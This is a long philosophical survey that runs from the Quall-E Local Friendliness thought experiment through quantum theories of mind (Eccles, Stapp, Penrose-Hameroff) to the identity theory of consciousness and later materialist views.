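Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, propose an experiment that would be harder to dismiss. The friend is a human-level artificial intelligence called Quall-E, running on a quantum computer. People first talk to it for as long as they like, while the computer runs normally. Then, for about a second, the computer runs in a way that Anna can reverse. Quall-E reads the state of one particle, thinks about the result and sends Anna a message. She either reads it or sends it back unread and reverses the whole computation. Ben has to be about a light-second away, most of the distance to the Moon.

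Their theorem combines locality and free choice into one assumption, local agency, and replaces absoluteness with three assumptions about thoughts, without mentioning observers. Physical supervenience is the claim that every thought supervenes on physical events in a limited region, such as a brain or a processor. Ego absolutism is the claim, which each reader has to make for herself, that "my communicable thoughts are absolutely real". Friendliness is the claim that if a system displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine. If human-level intelligence can run on a digital computer and engineers can build a large and fast enough quantum computer, these four claims cannot all be true.

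Under this proposal, nobody could dismiss the result by denying that the friend was an observer without also claiming that Quall-E's thoughts are less real than their own, although it talks as well as they do. Wiseman and colleagues also conclude that physicists who say quantum theory needs no interpretation are mistaken, since these physicists deny none of the six assumptions and must be wrong about at least one.

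In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent doubts that the theorem is complete, because the number of thinkers might change during the experiment. If a computer in a superposition of two thoughts contains two thinkers, there is no single thought for the proof to be about. Kent argues that this could happen even in versions of quantum theory with only one world. He also thinks the reasons for ego absolutism concern consciousness, not just human-level ability. That seems right, since Descartes was certain of his thoughts because he was aware of them.

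The experiment is a long way off. Wiseman and colleagues start from a computer roughly as powerful as a human brain and estimate that Quall-E would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected quantum bits. With foreseeable hardware, Quall-E would take almost 600 years to have a thought that takes a person one second, though they discuss ways to speed this up. They think Quall-E would have to consent, because it might object to losing a second of its life. Laux and Cavalcanti note that artificial intelligence has advanced remarkably since the proposal, while quantum computers lag far behind.

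### What each theory gives up

| Theory | What it gives up | Would the Quall-E experiment exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| De Broglie-Bohm | locality | yes |
| Superdeterminism | free choice | yes, if it matches quantum theory |
| Many worlds | absolute results: each belongs to a branch | yes |
| QBism | absolute results: each is one person's experience | yes |
| Relational quantum mechanics | absolute results: each is relative to a physical system | yes |
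| Albert and Loewer's single mind | the dependence of thoughts on physical events | yes |
| GRW | the claim that Quall-E's thoughts are as real as ours | yes |
| Consciousness causes collapse | the possibility of the quantum computer | no |
| Penrose's theory | human-level intelligence on a digital computer | no such friend could exist |

The entry for GRW depends on error correction. The theory's hits collapse the state of any large object, so a human Charlie would have a definite result that nobody could undo. But the hits are rare and random, and a quantum computer could correct them like any other error. Quall-E could therefore be in a superposition of two thoughts, with nothing in the physical state to pick out one of them.

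Some physicists hope to keep absolute results while giving up less. Mukherjee and Hance call Charlie's result a "pseudo event", because Anna may erase it as if it had never had a value. If Charlie has no result in the trials in which she erases it, step 2 fails. But Anna can make her choice after he has looked, so whether he saw anything would depend on what she did later. Mukherjee and Hance also derive a similar limit from a weaker form of absoluteness, in an experiment where the two laboratories take turns, and the predictions of quantum theory exceed that limit too.

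Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, has long argued that physicists cannot give up absolute results without undermining their evidence for quantum theory, which consists of results they have compared. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* (2026) raises the same worry, that without absolute results the data give no objective evidence, but answers that results can be both perspectival and objective. Adlam has recently proposed that the friend's result stays absolute while the orientation of the friend's laboratory relative to the outside world becomes indefinite.

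Di Biagio and de la Hamette (2026), in *Adlam's Frame*, reply that this changes the experiment. In Adlam's version, when Anna asks Charlie what he saw, she records the atom's direction relative to her own laboratory instead of his answer, so the theorem's limit does not apply to her scores. This seems right, but their answer to the worry about evidence is less conclusive. They say that physicists can still establish shared truths by interacting, much as objects can be at rest relative to one another although nothing is absolutely at rest. The comparison works only if observers can really find out one another's results, which some relativists deny.

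Others think that the case against absolute results was already strong without the new theorems. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that if the friend's result were absolute, it would be a kind of hidden variable for Wigner, and quantum theory is supposed to have none. Bohmians will readily accept that it is a hidden variable. Walleghem has also extended the problem from results to choices in *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026), which describes a case where the setting an observer chose may itself be a relative fact.

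### Relative to a stone or relative to a mind

Even if facts are relative to observers, they may not depend on minds. That depends on what counts as an observer. A train moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform is at rest relative to its own seats, and neither the platform nor the seats have minds.

In relational quantum mechanics, facts can be relative to a photon as easily as to a person. *Stable Facts, Relative Facts* (2020) therefore treats the photon experiment as a genuine violation and finds no conflict between it and the relational interpretation. Charlie's thoughts are relative facts too. He thinks "up" relative to himself but has no definite thought yet relative to Anna. Facts about minds are relative in the same way as all other facts, so minds cannot be what makes facts relative here.

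QBism ties results to perceivers, and the French physicist and philosopher Hervé Zwirn goes further in a view he calls convivial solipsism. In *Are events absolute?* (2025), Zwirn says that the wave function never collapses and that a measurement is an observer's perception selecting one part of it. On his view, each observer has her own reality, and no disagreement between observers can ever appear. *Reading Convivial Solipsism* (2026) adds that one should ask only what the friend saw in the friend's own perspective, not what the friend saw absolutely.

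A materialist can't easily accept Zwirn's view, because she explains perceivers by the matter they are made of, and on his view that matter has definite properties only for perceivers. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer his view to Rovelli's, because none of the five steps relies on Charlie perceiving anything. They require only that a result exists and that Anna can copy it.

Experiments with more capable friends could test more directly whether consciousness collapses quantum states. If the scores kept exceeding the limit up to Quall-E, and Quall-E were conscious, then consciousness would not collapse quantum states, at least not within a second. If instead the scores stopped exceeding the limit once the friend could think, while a mindless computation of the same size still exceeded it, that would be the best evidence so far for Wigner's old view. A physicalist could still attribute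 the collapse to the physical organisation that makes thinking possible.

### Physicalism without one list of facts

The physicalist's formula about duplicates of our world presupposes one complete set of physical facts. Bohm's and Everett's theories both provide one, so a physicalist who accepts either can keep the formula unchanged, even though measurement results in Everett's theory are relative to branches.

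If results are relative to physical systems in a single world, she can say instead that the facts relative to each system fix everything else. Her list would have entries such as "relative to Charlie, the atom is up" and "relative to Anna, it is neither up nor down", and it would be complete in the way a list of all relative speeds is complete.

The philosopher Timotheus Riedel raises a problem for this repair in *Is Quantum Relativism Untameable?* He calls a relativist view "tame" if it includes absolute facts about what is the case relative to each observer and allows observers to learn one another's results, and he shows that the same theorem applies to tame views. The five steps still work if we replace "Charlie's score" with "Charlie's score relative to Charlie", provided there is an absolute fact about that relative score in every trial and Anna learns it when she asks. The tame relativist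 must therefore still give up locality or free choice, and if she is willing to do that, she could have kept absolute results.

Riedel calls the remaining views "feral". In one kind, facts about relative facts are relative too, and so on without end, which is the official position in relational quantum mechanics. In the other kind, observers can never really learn one another's results. Either way, no single list includes everyone's facts. A physicalist who accepts a feral view can still hold that minds depend on matter, because she can say that, relative to any given system, there is no difference in mental facts without a difference in physical facts. But she can no longer talk about a physical duplicate of the whole world without saying relative to what, and she has to restate causal closure in the same way. Dualists have the same problem, because they also need to say which physical facts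 they mean when they deny that the physical facts fix the mental ones.

Some versions of physicalism need no change. Montero and Papineau's claim that nothing is irreducibly mental does not involve a complete set of facts, and it is compatible with results that hold relative to a stone. Token identity is also unaffected, since relative to Charlie, his thought can be an event in his brain.

Physical supervenience is one of the assumptions of the Quall-E theorem that someone could reject, but it is not the same claim as physicalism, even though *Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) calls it "Physicalism". A dualist can accept it if it covers only worlds with our laws, and a physicalist can reject it if she thinks that the physical basis of a thought extends beyond the brain or processor. That paper proposes a modified assumption to cover such views. Wiseman and colleagues reply that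 the thoughts in their experiment last a second or less and occur while Quall-E is cut off from its surroundings, so their basis cannot extend beyond it. If they are right, a physicalist has to reject one of the other five assumptions, and physicalism itself gives her no reason to keep all five.

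## Quantum processes in the brain: Eccles, Stapp and Penrose

The Quall-E experiment needs a computer that nobody can build yet, but several scientists have looked in the brain for a link between quantum physics and the mind. John Eccles, an Australian neurophysiologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, wanted to find a place where an immaterial mind could act on the brain. Roger Penrose wanted a physical process that could explain consciousness. Henry Stapp, whose theory has the observer's mind choose which quantity to measure, wanted to show that conscious effort can steer the brain.

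### The causal argument and quantum chance

Eccles and Stapp both had to get past the best-known argument for physicalism. Montero and Papineau's argument about irreducibly mental causes is one form of it. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives the usual form, taken from David Papineau's earlier work:

1. Every physical event has a complete physical cause, which either is sufficient for the event or fully determines its chance.
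2. Every mental event has physical effects.
3. The physical effects of mental events do not all have two independent causes.
4. Mental events are therefore physical events.

The first premise is causal closure, which implies that if Anna's wish for coffee moves her hand, the movement also has a complete physical cause in her nerves and muscles. It would be very odd if every deliberate movement had two separate complete causes, as when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment. So her wish must be part of the physical cause.

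One can avoid the conclusion by denying the second premise and saying that wishes and pains are by-products of the brain that have no effects. William James objected to this in the nineteenth century, and *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* takes up his objection. Harmful things tend to be painful and useful things pleasant. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured this pattern, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence. A dualist who finds this convincing has to deny closure instead.

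Papineau defends closure on historical grounds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). Leibniz saw that the mechanical philosophy left no way for Descartes's immaterial mind to affect matter. Newton's physics allowed more kinds of force, and his early followers listed mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. Papineau thinks physiologists' failure to find such forces, to which he and Montero also appeal, finally discredited them in the twentieth century.

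Quantum chance seems to reopen the question of whether the physical world is causally closed. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* notes that Papineau has worded closure in different ways, and that only the wording that lets physical causes fix the chances is compatible with random decay. *Varieties of Causal Closure* adds that events with no cause of any kind would still fall outside the principle. But the Born rule gives each measurement result a definite chance, so quantum events are not lawless in that way.

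Suppose that whether Anna lifts her cup depends on one random event in her brain. The Born rule gives that event a 30 per cent chance, based on her brain's physical state, and an immaterial mind picks the result. If the mind's choices match that probability, she lifts the cup on about thirty mornings in a hundred, even if she wants coffee on ninety of them. If she lifts it on all ninety, the chance was not 30 per cent, and the Born rule fails in her brain.

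A dualist could not hide the mind's influence by spreading it over many events, because quantum theory also gives probabilities for combinations of events. Suppose a movement needs ten independent events, each with a 30 per cent chance. Quantum theory predicts that all ten will happen together about six times in a million. If a mind made them happen together on 30 per cent of occasions, while each event's own frequency stayed at 30 per cent, the combination would occur some fifty thousand times too often.

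Papineau concludes that a separate mental cause must make a difference to the chances of physical effects, which it can't do if prior physical circumstances have already fixed those chances. He is right that quantum chance does not by itself allow an immaterial mind to affect the physical world. Whether closure is true is a separate question. Bishop, in *The Hidden Premise in the Causal Argument for Physicalism*, objects that physical laws describe what will happen only if nothing else interferes. The causal argument therefore needs the premise that nothing non-physical interferes, which is very close to its conclusion. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks closure follows from the laws of physics, but it is less damaging to Papineau, whose evidence for closure comes from what physiologists have found.

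### Why conservation of energy does not settle it

A popular argument holds that an immaterial mind could not move matter without violating the conservation of energy. This argument is weak even if collapse theories such as CSL, which also violate conservation, are false. Butterfield adds that the energy involved might be too small for anyone to have noticed, though he admits that the dualist ought to show this. Quantum physicists questioned the principle twice, which shows how ready they were to drop it. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average in atomic processes, but experiments soon refuted the proposal. A few years later, electrons from radioactive nuclei seemed to carry away too little energy, and Bohr again considered giving up the principle, until Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino,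 carried the rest.

Even a strict principle of energy conservation would not exclude mental forces. Papineau points out that many late nineteenth-century scientists accepted conservation and also believed in "nervous energy", which a mind could store and then release as movement. Conservation required only that such a force obey strict laws. It also applies only to isolated systems, and someone who believes that a soul acts on the brain does not think the brain is isolated.

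### Eccles and the synapse

Eccles hoped to avoid the question of energy. Following a suggestion by the physicist Henry Margenau, he compared the mind to a quantum probability field. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, he described such a field as having "neither mass nor energy" yet producing effects at very small sites. Eccles (1986), in *Do Mental Events Cause Neural Events Analogously to the Probability Fields*, looked for these sites at the synapses, where nerve cells pass signals to one another.

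At a chemical synapse, the sending cell stores transmitter molecules in small bags called vesicles. When an impulse arrives, a vesicle may fuse with the cell's membrane and release its contents into the gap, a process called exocytosis, but often none does. In 1992 Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that a quantum event triggers the release. In their model, a particle-like disturbance tunnels through an energy barrier, crossing it without enough energy to climb over.

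The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) gives their estimates. At room temperature, quantum processes can be distinguished from thermal ones at energies above about a hundredth of an electronvolt. Over a few nanometres, this requires an effective mass of less than ten electron masses. Their model gives a release probability between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with observation.

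So far this is ordinary physics, and a physicalist can accept it. Eccles then added that an intention works by "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis". He and Beck gave no further justification, and the tunnelling calculation doesn't provide any. The comparison with a probability field doesn't help either. In quantum theory the physical situation determines the probabilities, so if an intention can raise them, quantum theory is wrong at synapses.

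One synapse is also nowhere near enough, because thousands of nerve cells take part in a thought. The physicist Klaus Hepp objected that random events at separate synapses would just make a noisy network. Eccles answered that each elementary unit of mind, which he called a psychon, acts on a whole bundle of nerve fibres with a very large number of synapses. This would give the mind more influence over action, but it also makes the proposal easier to refute. With 100,000 independent synapses, raising each one's chance of release from 30 to 31 per cent would add about a thousand releases, roughly seven times the usual random variation. An influence strong enough to move an arm should therefore be statistically detectable.

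Nobody has reported one. The physics of the trigger is unsettled too. *The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex* (2018) describes the tunnelling objects in the original model as "unidentified". Beck himself wrote in 2001 that science, by its nature, cannot answer questions about the mind.

### Stapp and the choice of question

In Stapp's account, the mind acts before chance comes in. Stapp (2008), in *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, divides a measurement into two steps. The experimenter first chooses a question, such as whether an atom's spin is up or down rather than left or right. The answer is then random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Von Neumann called the physical side of the experimenter's choice "process 1". Stapp emphasises that no quantum law, "statistical or otherwise", governs it.

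The choice of what to measure can change what happens. An atom in the state "certain to go up" always goes up if Anna measures up versus down. If she measures left versus right first, the result is random, and the atom then goes up only half the time when she measures up versus down. Her choice has changed the atom's behaviour without violating the Born rule, which gives a way around the difficulty that Eccles faced.

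In Stapp's theory Anna puts such questions to her own brain. When she means to raise her arm, she in effect asks whether her brain is in the state that raises it. If the answer is yes, she can keep it in that state by asking again and again. This is the quantum Zeno effect, which would also keep a sleeper from ever waking if consciousness could not be in a superposition. Physicists have produced the effect in the laboratory. Suppose a magnetic field would turn an atom's spin from up to down in one second. A single check at the end of that second never finds the spin up. With ten evenly spaced checks, there is a 78 per cent chance that all of them find it up, and with a hundred the chance is nearly 98 per cent.

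Stapp (2008), in *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics*, concludes that contemporary physics includes neither causal closure nor the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's version of supervenience, the claim that bodily processes wholly determine our mental life. Stapp thinks physicalists took both ideas from classical physics and failed to notice that physicists had moved beyond it.

Stapp is right that the textbook rules do not say what settles the experimenter's choice. But physicists use those rules to predict what an atom will do and leave the experimenter out of the calculation. Similarly, an engineer's equations for a bridge do not predict which lorries will cross it, but this does not show that lorries are exempt from physics. In Bell tests, random number generators select the measurements instead of experimenters. The theories of de Broglie and Bohm, GRW and Everett all cover experimenters as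 well as atoms, so they have no such gap. Stapp's argument therefore depends on his interpretation. Even if physics does not entail supervenience, supervenience may still be true.

The philosopher David Bourget argued in 2004 that if the Zeno effect were how we act freely, weakness of will would be everywhere. Anna can choose the question, but chance decides the first answer, and if the answer is no, she has nothing worth holding in place. In 2015 Stapp changed his theory in a way that would help, proposing that nature's answers are not truly random and that the values in observers' minds bias them. This gives the mind more control, but the Born rule would then be wrong, so Stapp loses his advantage over Eccles.

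### Whether superpositions last in a brain

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly decoherence would destroy superpositions in the brain. When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the cell were in a superposition of firing and not firing, those ions would be in two places at once, and every water molecule or ion that collided with them would carry away information about their positions.

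| | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark: nerve cell both firing and not firing | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Tegmark: superposition in a microtubule | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues' correction for microtubules | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with further assumptions that favour Penrose | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Processes in nerve cells | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

Christof Koch and Hepp made a similar point in *Nature* in 2006. Firing and chemical transmission each involve thousands of ions or molecules, which destroys coherence, so in their view nerve cells can exchange only classical information.

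Stapp answers that his theory does not need long-lived superpositions, because decoherence leaves the brain in a mixture of many nearly classical possibilities and something still has to select one of them. Bourget agreed that arguments from decoherence do not refute Stapp's theory. In his 2008 model, Stapp ties experiences to synchronous oscillations in well-separated parts of the brain. He claims that neither decoherence nor heat appreciably disrupts the Zeno effect there.

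This seems right about selection but wrong about the Zeno effect. Frequent checks help only because the chance of leaving a state at first grows with the square of the time. After decoherence sets in, it grows in proportion to the time, at some rate r. If Anna divides a period T into n parts and checks after each, the total chance of leaving is about n × r(T/n) = rT, however many times she checks. To have any effect, she must ask her questions faster than decoherence sets in, which with Tegmark's figure for microtubules means more than 10 trillion questions a second. Danko Georgiev reached the same conclusion in 2015 by simulating an electron in an ion channel. Large oscillations may well survive decoherence better than superposed ions do, but only because they behave classically, and frequent observation doesn't stop a classical oscillation.

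### Penrose, Hameroff and microtubules

Penrose argued that a mathematician's insight does not consist simply in following a sound algorithm, meaning a set of rules that a computer could carry out and that never leads to a falsehood. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such algorithm for arithmetic, a true statement that the algorithm cannot prove. Penrose reasoned that a mathematician who knows the algorithm is sound can see that this statement is true, so she is not simply following the algorithm.

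Butterfield regards it as uncontroversial that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm. Penrose needs the stronger and very controversial conclusion that they do not unconsciously use a sound algorithm either. The rules in a mathematician's head might be sound but too complicated for anyone to verify. They might also be slightly unsound, since mathematicians make mistakes.

If Penrose is right, some process in the brain cannot be simulated by any computer. Random collapse would not qualify, because a computer can imitate it with random numbers. Penrose thinks that classical physics and ordinary quantum theory are computable, so he looks for the process in a future theory of collapse. Butterfield is willing to grant that mathematical understanding is not algorithmic, but he isn't convinced that the rest of physics is algorithmic.

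Penrose's proposal is that gravity collapses the quantum state. If an object is in a superposition of two places, the superposition lasts for about

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two distributions of mass. For a ball of mass m and radius r that is in two clearly separate places, E_G is roughly Gm²/r, with G the constant in Newton's law. A water droplet a thousandth of a millimetre in radius would collapse in about a tenth of a second. A droplet ten times as wide would need only about a millionth of a second, because E_G grows with the fifth power of the radius.

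Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthesiologist, suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres across that help to support cells and carry materials around inside them. In his and Penrose's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), the tubulin proteins in these tubes enter a joint superposition that extends over many nerve cells. When the superposition reaches the limit set by the formula, it collapses, and the collapse is an elementary moment of consciousness. For a collapse every 25 milliseconds, in step with one of the brain's well-known rhythms, E_G must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that this takes around 10¹⁰ tubulins.

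In Penrose's theory, gravity causes collapse, in rocks as well as in brains, and no mind chooses the question or the answer. López-Corredoira's *Quantum mechanics and free will* is therefore wrong to include him, with Wigner and Stapp, among the dualists who hold that the mind collapses the quantum state. If the collapse law is not computable, the physical state may still determine the outcome or its chances. Butterfield concludes that physicalism would then be intact, although the way the physical fixes the mental would surprise most physicalists.

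*Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) objects that Orch OR makes consciousness useless, because collapses produce consciousness but are not produced by it. This would be a serious fault if an experience were something over and above the collapse, but if it is the collapse, it has whatever effects the collapse has. Hameroff and Penrose's description of collapses outside brains as "proto-conscious" is more awkward for a physicalist. If they mean that a faint kind of experience is a basic feature of nature, then physicalism is false on Wilson's definition, and the theory is closer to panpsychism.

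### The evidence on Orch OR

Decoherence is the oldest objection. The theory needs superpositions that last about 25 milliseconds, 250 billion times as long as Tegmark estimated. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and the physicist Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition, but even their corrected time is at least 250 times too short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quantum approaches, the even longer times in the table depend on particular assumptions of the theory.

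Physicists have tested the gravitational part separately. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes that in the related model of the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi, collapse should give off radiation, because random collapses jostle charged particles and make them radiate. In 2020 Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. The predicted amount of radiation depends on how widely the model spreads the mass of each nucleus. In the simplest version, the mass is spread over the width of the nucleus's wave function, about 0.05 ångströms in the germanium crystal. The detector recorded so little radiation that the spread must be at least 0.5 ångströms, which rules out the simplest version.

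Some of the same physicists, together with Diósi, concluded in 2022 that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on that version. Penrose can avoid this conclusion because he has never committed himself to exact equations for the collapse, and the prediction of radiation comes from Diósi's. But without exact equations, his proposal also leaves less to test.

The biological evidence is more encouraging. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. The rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose their righting reflex. Wiest has since presented this as support for a quantum basis of consciousness. The result is evidence that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. But nerve cells depend on microtubules for transport and structure, so interfering with them could affect anaesthesia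 without any superposition.

Also in 2024, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues found signs of superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. Tryptophan, an amino acid present throughout microtubules, absorbs ultraviolet light, and many tryptophans acting as one quantum system can re-emit the energy faster than each could alone. This effect occurs in the structure Orch OR relies on, and it weakens the claim that warm, wet tissue cannot support quantum effects. But it involves light and lasts a tiny fraction of a microsecond, whereas Orch OR needs displaced masses to stay superposed for 25 milliseconds.

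Critics have also asked why microtubules should matter to consciousness, since liver cells have them too. López-Corredoira mentions patients who can show two wills after surgeons separate their brain hemispheres. He takes this to mean that nerve connections, not a quantum state across the whole brain, hold a mind together. Hameroff could reply that the superpositions he proposes spread through those same connections. The theory needs tubulin superpositions that last long enough and a collapse caused by gravity, but no experiment has yet shown either.

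### Quantum effects in nerve cells

Biologists may yet find important quantum effects in the brain. The review *Quantum biology* calls Orch OR "highly debated" but finds more concrete evidence that tunnelling helps ions pass through channels and affects the release of neurotransmitters. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that the spins of phosphorus nuclei in certain calcium phosphate molecules stay entangled for hours or even days, and could coordinate neurotransmitter release across many cells. Researchers can test this with lithium isotopes, which are chemically alike but have different nuclear spins, and some animal experiments have found that the isotopes have different effects.

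None of these effects by itself would favour materialism or spiritualism. Tunnelling and entanglement are physical processes that occur in stars and computer chips as well as in nerve cells. If Fisher is right, the physical state of a brain includes more entanglement than physiologists thought, but a physicalist will still say that this state fixes what the person thinks, and a dualist can still say that the soul acts on it.

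Behaviour that fits quantum mathematics is even weaker evidence for quantum processes in the brain. People answer two survey questions differently depending on which comes first, and psychologists have modelled this with the mathematics of quantum measurement, where order also matters. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry explains that such patterns can arise in a brain whose activity is entirely classical.

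A departure from quantum probabilities would trouble a physicalist if it depended on what somebody intended. If vesicles released their transmitter more often than the Born rule predicts whenever Anna tried to move her arm, and at no other time, Eccles would credit her soul, Broad might propose a special law for living brains, and the physicalist would have to find a physical cause that everybody had missed. Physiologists can look for such a departure without first deciding what consciousness is, but so far they have not found one.

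## Whether a materialist must hold that consciousness is a brain process

Even if physiologists never find the departure from quantum probabilities that Eccles needed, and brains obey the same laws as everything else, materialism could still be false. Anna's headache might be something that happens in her brain, or something else that always accompanies what happens there. In the 1950s a few philosophers gave the simplest answer open to a materialist, that the headache is a process in the brain. Most materialists have since given up that answer, and they may never have needed it.

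### Identity as a discovery

Around 1950 many philosophers in Britain thought that to believe or want something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the Oxford psychologist U. T. Place accepted this for beliefs and wants, but not for pains, dreams or the way things look, which he took to be real events inside people. He asked whether anyone who admits such events has to be a dualist.

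The usual objection to identifying consciousness with a brain process came from language. People could describe their pains before they knew that brains had anything to do with them, and it is not a contradiction to say that someone is in pain although nothing is going on in his brain. Place replied that "is" can state a definition, as in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", or a fact learned by observation, as in "his table is an old packing case". "Table" and "packing case" differ in meaning, but here they refer to the same object. Place thought that consciousness might be a brain process in this second sense.

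A correlation between consciousness and a brain process would not be enough to show that they are the same thing. The tides are correlated with the position of the moon, but nobody thinks that the tide is the moon. Physicists do identify lightning with a motion of electric charges, because such a motion through the air explains why people see a flash. Place concluded that physiologists would establish that consciousness is a brain process if they could use what happens in people's brains to explain what those people report about their experiences.

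Place thought that one mistake, which he called the phenomenological fallacy, made it look harder than it is to identify consciousness with a brain process. The mistake is to assume that someone who sees a green after-image is describing a green object on an inner screen. Since nothing in front of her or in her brain is green, that object would have to be non-physical. Place held that she is instead reporting the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light.

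Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended a stricter form of the thesis, that sensations are brain processes in the sense in which 7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5. His main reason was simplicity. If dualists are right, physics will one day explain everything about an organism except its sensations, which will depend on special laws of their own. Smart expected physicists to find new basic laws connecting simple things such as particles, but he could not believe in a basic law that applied only to arrangements of billions of neurons. Broad believed in such laws, so the argument counts against emergentists as much as dualists. It is not a proof, and Smart called it largely a confession of faith.

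Smart answered eight objections to the view that consciousness is a brain process. One was that a peasant who knows nothing about nerves can talk about his aches. Smart replied that the peasant can also talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity. Another was that Smart could imagine being turned to stone and still feeling pain. He replied that he could also imagine that lightning is not electrical, even though it is.

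The objection that worried Smart most came from Max Black. Even if an experience is a brain process, people seem to recognise it by some feature, such as a yellowish-orange look, that no physiologist would list. The brain process would then have a non-physical property. Smart replied that reports of experience do not mention any such feature. "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly "something is going on in me like what goes on when I am awake and looking at an orange in good light." This leaves open what is going on, just as "someone is in the room" leaves open whether it is the doctor. The reply works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and Smart was not sure that they can.

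Smart also thought that no experiment could complete the case. Experiments can show that pains go with events in the brain and not in the heart or liver, but not that a pain is the brain event rather than a by-product with no effects. He compared the by-product view with the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that the Earth came into being about 4000 BC with fossils already in its rocks. Both views fit every observation, but both require us to accept an enormous number of unexplained facts.

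Place and Smart thought that consciousness is a brain process but might not have been. In lectures he gave in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that if it is one, it could not have been anything else. If lightning is an electric discharge, there could never have been lightning without one. When we think we are imagining lightning without a discharge, we are imagining something else that looks like lightning. A materialist cannot explain away a stone in pain this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. She needs another account of why pain without a brain seems possible.

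### What later materialists gave up

Hilary Putnam raised a more practical difficulty in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). If pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain, then every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain must be in that state, as must any creature on another planet that feels pain, and nothing that cannot feel pain can be in it. Putnam admitted that this could turn out to be true, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes separately. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in people than in octopuses.

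Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, meaning a state defined by what leads to it and what it leads to. For example, a ticket machine that needs two coins has a state of having received one, in which a second coin produces a ticket. It can be in that state whether it contains cogs or microchips. Similarly, pain might be the state that damage to the body normally produces and that leads to wincing, distress and attempts to escape. This view, called functionalism, does not entail materialism because, as Putnam remarked, a body together with a soul could have the right functional organisation. A materialist functionalist adds that only physical things actually play the roles that define mental states.

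David Lewis defended the identity theory by arguing that pain can be one state in people and another in octopuses, much as the winning number changes from one lottery to the next. Other philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Jerry Fodor, accepted only token identity, the view that each particular mental event is a physical event.

Eliminativists went further and denied that some mental things exist at all. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires belong to a bad theory that neuroscientists will replace, as chemists replaced the theory of caloric. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, cites Daniel Dennett and Georges Rey as philosophers who deny that felt qualities exist. Keith Frankish calls a view of this kind illusionism. He agrees that people think their experiences have a private, indescribable feel, but holds that the task is to explain why they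 think so.

Critics answer that illusions are possible about everything except conscious experience. A stick in water can look bent and be straight, but if Anna seems to be in pain, she is in pain. An illusionist replies that "seems" here means only that her brain represents her as having a certain feel, and a representation can be wrong. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the belief people are surest of, and most materialists would rather not.

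### Fixed, identical or explained

These positions rest on three different claims about consciousness: that the physical facts determine it, that it is identical with a physical process, and that a physical process can explain it.

| View | Do the physical facts fix it? | Is each kind of experience a kind of brain process? | Can physical facts explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and Smart | yes | yes | yes |
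| Materialist functionalism | yes | no | yes |
| Token identity alone | leaves open | no, only each particular experience | leaves open |
| Illusionism | yes, so far as there is anything to fix | no | yes, by explaining why people believe in felt qualities |
| Broad's emergentism | only under our laws | no | no |

Materialism, in the modern sense, entails that the physical facts fix consciousness. Kim calls this supervenience claim "minimal physicalism", the least a physicalist must accept. Materialism does not entail that each kind of experience is a kind of brain process, because a materialist can accept Putnam's point that octopuses could feel pain through physical processes different from ours.

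Whether materialism entails that consciousness can be explained depends on what counts as an explanation. Nobody thinks materialism guarantees that humans are clever enough to find one. Some physicalists hold that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts could work out which creatures are in pain. Others think the physical facts could fix everything without allowing anyone to deduce it. Broad was therefore attacking a view that only some physicalists hold when he argued that his archangel could not deduce the smell of ammonia.

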